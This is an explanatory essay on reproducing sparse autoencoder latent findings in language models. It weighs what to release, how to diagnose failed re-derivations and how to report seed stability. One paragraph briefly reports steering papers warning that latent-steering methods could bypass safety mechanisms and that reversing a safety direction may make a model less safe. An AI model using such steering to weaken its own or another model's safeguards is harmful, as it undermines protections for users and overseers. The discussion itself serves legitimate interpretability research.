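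A group, a subspace or a labelled direction found in one language model has no direct meaning in the coordinates of another, although a second team can repeat the calculation there. Even for the same model, consistent dictionaries usually need matching, because the guarantee in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* does not fix the order or sign of the latents. If activities can be negative, latent 4,217 might have an activity of 5 on citations in one dictionary, while its counterpart in another has an activity of −5 and the opposite decoder vector. Both add the same vector to the reconstruction, but a reader who searches only for positive cosines would miss the match.

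## Choosing what to release

A team that has finished its study of latent 4,217 can print the index alone, add the SAE's weights, publish the selection procedure with its evaluation metric, or release everything. Each package lets readers check different things:

| Package | Re-run? | Re-derive? | Extend to another model? | Cost | Error that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | Only if the SAE is already public | No | No | None | Almost any, including a mistyped index |
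| Index with SAE weights | Yes | No, readers have to guess how to look for the latent | Only to close relatives of the model, with the frozen SAE | Hosting, a licence check and a record that identifies the files | The latent exists only in this SAE, or the team picked the best of many |
| Selection procedure with metrics | No | Yes | Yes | Clean code, texts that others may use, and trials on new SAEs | The team's own code picked a different latent from the one that the written procedure picks |
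| All of these | Yes | Yes | Yes | The sum of the above | A flaw in the shared texts, or failed attempts that the team left out |

These entries assume that the language model is public. If the SAE is public too, its exact name and an index are enough to re-run a latent, even one that nobody has documented. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study that uses SAE latents to choose training data, prints the indices of its most important latents in Google's Gemma Scope 2. Of the top four, latents 1198, 329 and 1067 had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia, and latent 329 also had no explanation. The site describes latent 1198 as "possessive 's". A reader can still test that description by running the SAE on text with and without possessives, which would be impossible with the description alone.

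NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, lets researchers choose what to release. Its checklist, reproduced in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), accepts detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released checkpoint as ways to make results reproducible, and doesn't require code. A paper that provides only a procedure and one that provides only an SAE checkpoint could therefore both comply, although readers can check different things with each.

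The data behind *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* come close to the fullest package. A table links each claim to its files, and a script recomputes every number so that readers can compare the output with a saved copy. The script takes about a minute without the parts that load weights. The researchers also list what they left out, such as the activations, which readers can regenerate from a public model and dataset. For one experiment, they published the starting SAEs and the measurements from each later step, but not the later SAEs. Readers can therefore recompute the reported shares but can't detect a mistake in the measurements, although the researchers write that the omission loses nothing for verification.

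### Release statements and their reasons

Researchers rarely, if ever, say they are withholding SAE indices and offering a procedure instead. The closest examples all differ from this in some important way.

Benchmarks are one example. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) released code that others can run on their own SAEs. Fixed indices would be useless for this, but the benchmark does not replace a finding about particular latents.

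When the weights are private, researchers may publish both indices and a way of searching. *Scaling Monosemanticity* searched mainly by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a single relevant prompt and inspecting the latents most active on a chosen token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five include the latent for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Outsiders can't run these latents, but they can try the same prompt on another model's SAE. A person still has to choose among the most active latents, so the search alone doesn't determine which one to use.

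*Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which selects layers of a model instead of latents, released its selection rule, configuration files and the resulting layer selections. Because of licences, it did not redistribute model weights or raw text, and it directs users to the original providers and their terms. A team with copyrighted court reports could likewise publish a script that fetches the passages.

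*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) withholds some material because of concern about misuse. The paper tests probes that detect risky requests from a model's activations, and some of the test requests contained sensitive instructions. It omits the request text, labels the main scores with opaque identifiers and keeps the mapping to the restricted records private. These measures protect the text rather than the position of a latent, and the paper acknowledges that they limit full reconstruction. It also warns that someone who already has the private data could still use exact scores to identify a record.

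Two papers on steering raise a broader safety concern, though both published their methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes a way to choose latents for steering and warns that others could use such methods to bypass safety mechanisms. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) notes that reversing the sign of a direction that makes a model safer may make the model less safe.

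The most obvious reason to omit an index is that it is valid for only one SAE, but none of these release statements gives that reason.

### Should a paper leave the index out?

An index looks like a permanent identifier, so a reader who finds that latent 4,217 in a new SAE is active on closing brackets may conclude that the citation result was wrong. Replacing the number with a name doesn't solve this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tried to name a sample of latents, but in every setting more than nine in ten got no name, so names could not be compared across seeds either.

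Without the index, the team also has to make a claim that others can test on SAEs that don't exist yet. "Latent 4,217 is active on citations" applies to only one SAE file, whereas "This procedure finds a citation detector in most SAEs trained on this layer" could fail every time someone trains another SAE, so we learn more about the language model if it holds up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent calls for interpretability claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible, and a claim about a procedure meets those criteria better.

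Both arguments are reasons to publish a procedure, but neither is a good reason to withhold the index, which takes up only a few characters. Readers who have the weights can use the index to check the original measurement exactly, and those who also have the procedure can use it to detect selective reporting. Suppose the team inspected its 50 highest-ranked latents and wrote about the only one with a tidy description. A reader who runs the procedure on the original SAE and finds latent 4,217 in 38th place can ask why the 37 latents ranked above it weren't reported. Without the index, the reader wouldn't know which latent to look for.

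Saved indices also help a team find its own mistakes. Noël describes a program that drew its sample from the latents active in all his SAEs. If that set changed by a single latent, the program drew an almost entirely different sample. He corrected the program, but part of the analysis still read the old files. As a result, he compared two amounts of text using samples that had only 7 of 240 latents in common, and mistook the difference between the samples for an effect of the amount of text. His code now compares files only if they share at least 80% of their latents, a check that works only if the files record which latents they contain.

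The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold only the index, because anyone can recover it by running the procedure if the procedure and the SAE are public. A team with a serious concern would also have to restrict the procedure, the texts or the weights, and could give independent reviewers access to them. Other researchers would then lose much more than the index, and the team should state which claims those researchers can no longer check.

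Readers may assume that an index carries over to other SAEs, but printing it with the SAE it belongs to addresses that risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, specifies each latent by the model, the source of the SAE and the index. A note such as "Latent 4,217 of this SAE checkpoint; other SAEs number their latents differently" would prevent most misunderstandings.

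### When a re-derivation fails

Suppose the original team reported an AUROC of 0.90 for latent 4,217 on its test texts. A second team trains an SAE with a new seed on the same layer of the same model and runs the published procedure. The top latent is number 9,360, with an AUROC of 0.70. This is below the required 0.85 and barely above the 0.66 that the best latent in a random SAE achieves. There are at least five possible explanations:

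| Explanation | Result that points to it | Released items that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The second team's code breaks a written rule and selects the wrong latent in the original SAE | SAE weights, index and written procedure |
| Underspecified procedure | Two programs follow every written rule and select different latents in the original SAE | The same items, plus the original code |
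| False claim | Latent 4,217 itself fails on new citations | SAE weights, index and evaluation metric |
| Split latent | Several latents in the new SAE together reproduce the contribution of latent 4,217 | SAE weights, index and texts |
| Missing latent | No small group in the new SAE reproduces it, but a probe on the raw activations detects citations | The same items, with labels for the texts |

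The second team can begin by running its code on the original SAE, which requires no training. If the code selects latent 4,217 and returns 0.90, then a coding error in the selection or an ambiguous instruction is unlikely. (The new SAE could still have a training fault, so the team should also check its reconstruction and whether it trained for long enough.)

Suppose the second team's code selects latent 812 instead. The team compares its scores with those from the original code and finds that its own code included the start-of-text token, while the original code did not. If the written procedure excludes this token, the second team made a coding error. If the procedure doesn't mention the token, both programs follow it, and the procedure is underspecified.

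Even a careful reproduction can leave such discrepancies unexplained. Noël implemented another group's method for finding latents that respond to a single token, exactly as specified. He found only 0.41 to 0.44 times as many such latents as the group had reported, though he appeared to use four times as much text. He reports this as an unexplained discrepancy in the detector and doesn't dispute the group's causal claim. Comparing the two lists of selected indices would be a natural next step.

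Even without the original SAE, the second team can test its code on an altered copy of its own. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses a copy with the latents in a new order. Each decoder vector is divided by a random factor between about 0.14 and 7.4, and the latent's encoder row and offset are multiplied by the same factor. What the latent adds to the reconstruction stays the same:

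(s·z_i) · (d_i/s) = z_i d_i

A sound procedure should therefore return the same latents under their new numbers. A procedure that counts a latent as active only above 1.0 could fail, because rescaling by 0.14 turns an activation of 5 into 0.7. The identity holds for ReLU SAEs. For JumpReLU SAEs, the thresholds must also be multiplied by the same factor, and for TopK SAEs, the rescaling must come after the SAE chooses its k largest entries.

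Next, the second team can test the original claim by running latent 4,217 on citations from court opinions that neither team has used. An AUROC of 0.89 would support the claim about this latent, regardless of the results from the new SAE, while 0.55 would suggest that the latent detects something specific to the original texts, perhaps the layout of one court's opinions. If the original team had released only its procedure, nobody else could run this test.

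If latent 4,217 passes, the remaining question is whether the new SAE has split it or lacks it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes a search that suits this problem. It tries to rebuild one latent's contribution from several latents in another SAE. Let c be the contribution of latent 4,217 over all the tokens, and c_j that of latent j in the new SAE. The search keeps a remainder r, which starts as c, and repeatedly subtracts the c_j that makes r smallest. Since

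‖r − c_j‖² = ‖r‖² − 2 r·c_j + ‖c_j‖²,

subtracting latent j helps only if 2 r·c_j is larger than ‖c_j‖². The search stops after eight latents, or when no latent reduces the squared remainder by more than a millionth of ‖c‖².

Suppose ‖c‖² is 100. If the new SAE has a federal-court latent that accounts for 55 of this and a state-court latent that accounts for 35, the squared remainder falls from 100 to 45 and then to 10. The best single match leaves 45, so the further drop to 10 is good evidence of a split. Suppose instead that the closest candidate is a latent for numbers in general, with r·c_j = 20 and ‖c_j‖² = 60. Subtracting it would raise the squared remainder to 100 − 40 + 60 = 120, so the search does not select it. If no other latent lowers the remainder either, the citation latent is missing from the new SAE.

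The size of each drop matters more than the number of latents, because such a low limit lets the search add latents that contribute almost nothing. Choosing up to eight out of 16,384 latents can also fit chance patterns in the text. The team should measure the final remainder on other passages and repeat the search for a few unrelated latents as a comparison.

A linear probe on the raw activations can then check whether the model still represents citations. If the probe reaches 0.93, citations are linearly detectable in the activations, but the new SAE has no latent for them. With enough labelled texts, the probe should do about as well as latent 4,217, because that latent's encoder row is itself a linear detector. If the probe fails on texts where latent 4,217 succeeds, that suggests the second team is reading the wrong layer or model revision.

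A split or missing latent doesn't contradict the original paper's claim about latent 4,217. It is evidence against a claim that the procedure finds a single citation detector in every SAE, although one failure can't show how often this happens. If the second team had only the procedure, it would have its score of 0.70 but little way to tell which of the five explanations was right. It could confirm the result for latent 4,217 with only the index and the SAE weights, but it would have no agreed way to search for a matching latent in other SAEs.

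### Reporting stability, and what it costs

Song and colleagues recommend treating consistency between runs as a standard measure of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They direct this mainly at teams that develop SAE methods, run benchmarks or train SAEs for others to use. For a one-off study on an established architecture, they accept that longer training or a wider search over settings can be a better use of resources. A team that doesn't measure consistency should list this as a limitation.

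Ghosh and colleagues ask for explicit reproducibility checks for claims about individual latents. For effects measured by removing a latent, Noël proposes four rules:

- State which token positions the measurement used and how many for each latent.
- Divide the effect by the length of the removed vector.
- Exclude special tokens before averaging, and check that the explained variance has the expected value.
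- Give the range of results across reasonable training choices for the SAE.

He examined five well-known papers that measure such effects. Only one stated which position it used, which was a single hand-picked token, and none reported dividing by the length of the removed vector. He stresses that the researchers may have taken precautions without describing them, and that an earlier draft of his own paper had the same gap.

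In Song and colleagues' experience, two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate of the average similarity between dictionaries. The usual objection to training with several seeds is the compute required, but many teams have enough for that many runs. However, so few runs provide little information about any one latent. With three runs in total, latent 4,217 has only two chances to reappear. If it reappears both times, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its reappearance probability is √0.05, or about 0.22.

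The amount of computation a run needs varies widely. Training the 540 small SAEs in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* took about 21 hours of processor time, or 2.4 minutes each, without a graphics card. This excludes extracting the activations and scoring the results. Each set of six SAEs that Noël trained took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Song and colleagues used only two seeds for their SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, because matching such wide dictionaries takes a lot of computation.

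Shortening the extra runs to save compute can make the comparison misleading. Ghosh and colleagues found few shared latents between BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. If a team trains its main SAE on the larger amount and its reruns on the smaller one, the citation latent could be missing from the reruns for that reason alone.

Some researchers object in principle that an SAE is merely a useful decomposition, for which perfect consistency is neither possible nor necessary. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable and makes a decomposition more useful. They also address the worry that strict standards would discourage exploration. Their answer, which seems sensible, is that single runs are fine for exploring, but claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

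A claim about a group of latents or a subspace can still hold when the individual latents change. This makes the argument that unstable latents make any higher-level explanation suspect less convincing. The stability test should apply to whatever the claim is about, whether that is a single latent, a group or a subspace.

Song and colleagues point out that consistency scores can also mislead, because researchers who prize consistency may overlook latents for rare subjects, such as minority groups or languages with little training text. Reporting similarity separately for rare and common latents would make the problem visible.

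### Advice for public SAEs, private SAEs and small projects

A team that used a public SAE has little reason to release less than the full package. It can print the index with the record that identifies the SAE, and publish the code for the selection procedure, the texts or a script that fetches them, and the result for every SAE it tried. The scores of all latents in the original SAE are also worth including, because they let a second team compare its scores latent by latent instead of comparing only the top-scoring one. For 16,384 latents, the scores take up 64 kilobytes at 32-bit precision.

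If the SAE is private but the language model is public, the procedure and metrics are the most valuable part of the release. The team can also train a smaller SAE that it is free to publish and run the procedure on it, so that readers can check at least one case from start to finish. The team should still report the feature's index in the private SAE, since outsiders can use it if that SAE becomes public later, as happened with the SAEs in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

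If the language model is also private, outsiders can only apply the procedure to other models, and success there would not confirm the original finding. The team can host a tool that shows the latent's activity on text users choose, or let an independent reviewer run the tests. It can also publish hashes of the files it withholds. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* prints the first 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash of its internal protocol. Its forecasts were also saved before 360 of the training runs started, which any team can easily do to guard against adjusting its predictions afterwards.

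A small project can avoid most of the work by using a public SAE. It needs the exact revision, the index, a short script and a set of test texts that played no part in choosing the latent. Running the script on a second public SAE for the same site takes little extra time. Success there is encouraging, though a shared seed may have helped, and failure may come from a difference in width or sparsity. SAEs that others have trained with several seeds provide a better test. Paulo and Belrose, for example, published SAE checkpoints with their seed experiments, so a project that can use the same language model and layer may not need to train anything.

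If even that is too much, the project can limit its claim to the SAE it studied, for example, "Latent 4,217 of this SAE is active on legal citations; we have not tested other seeds." This is a modest result, but another team can check it in an afternoon.
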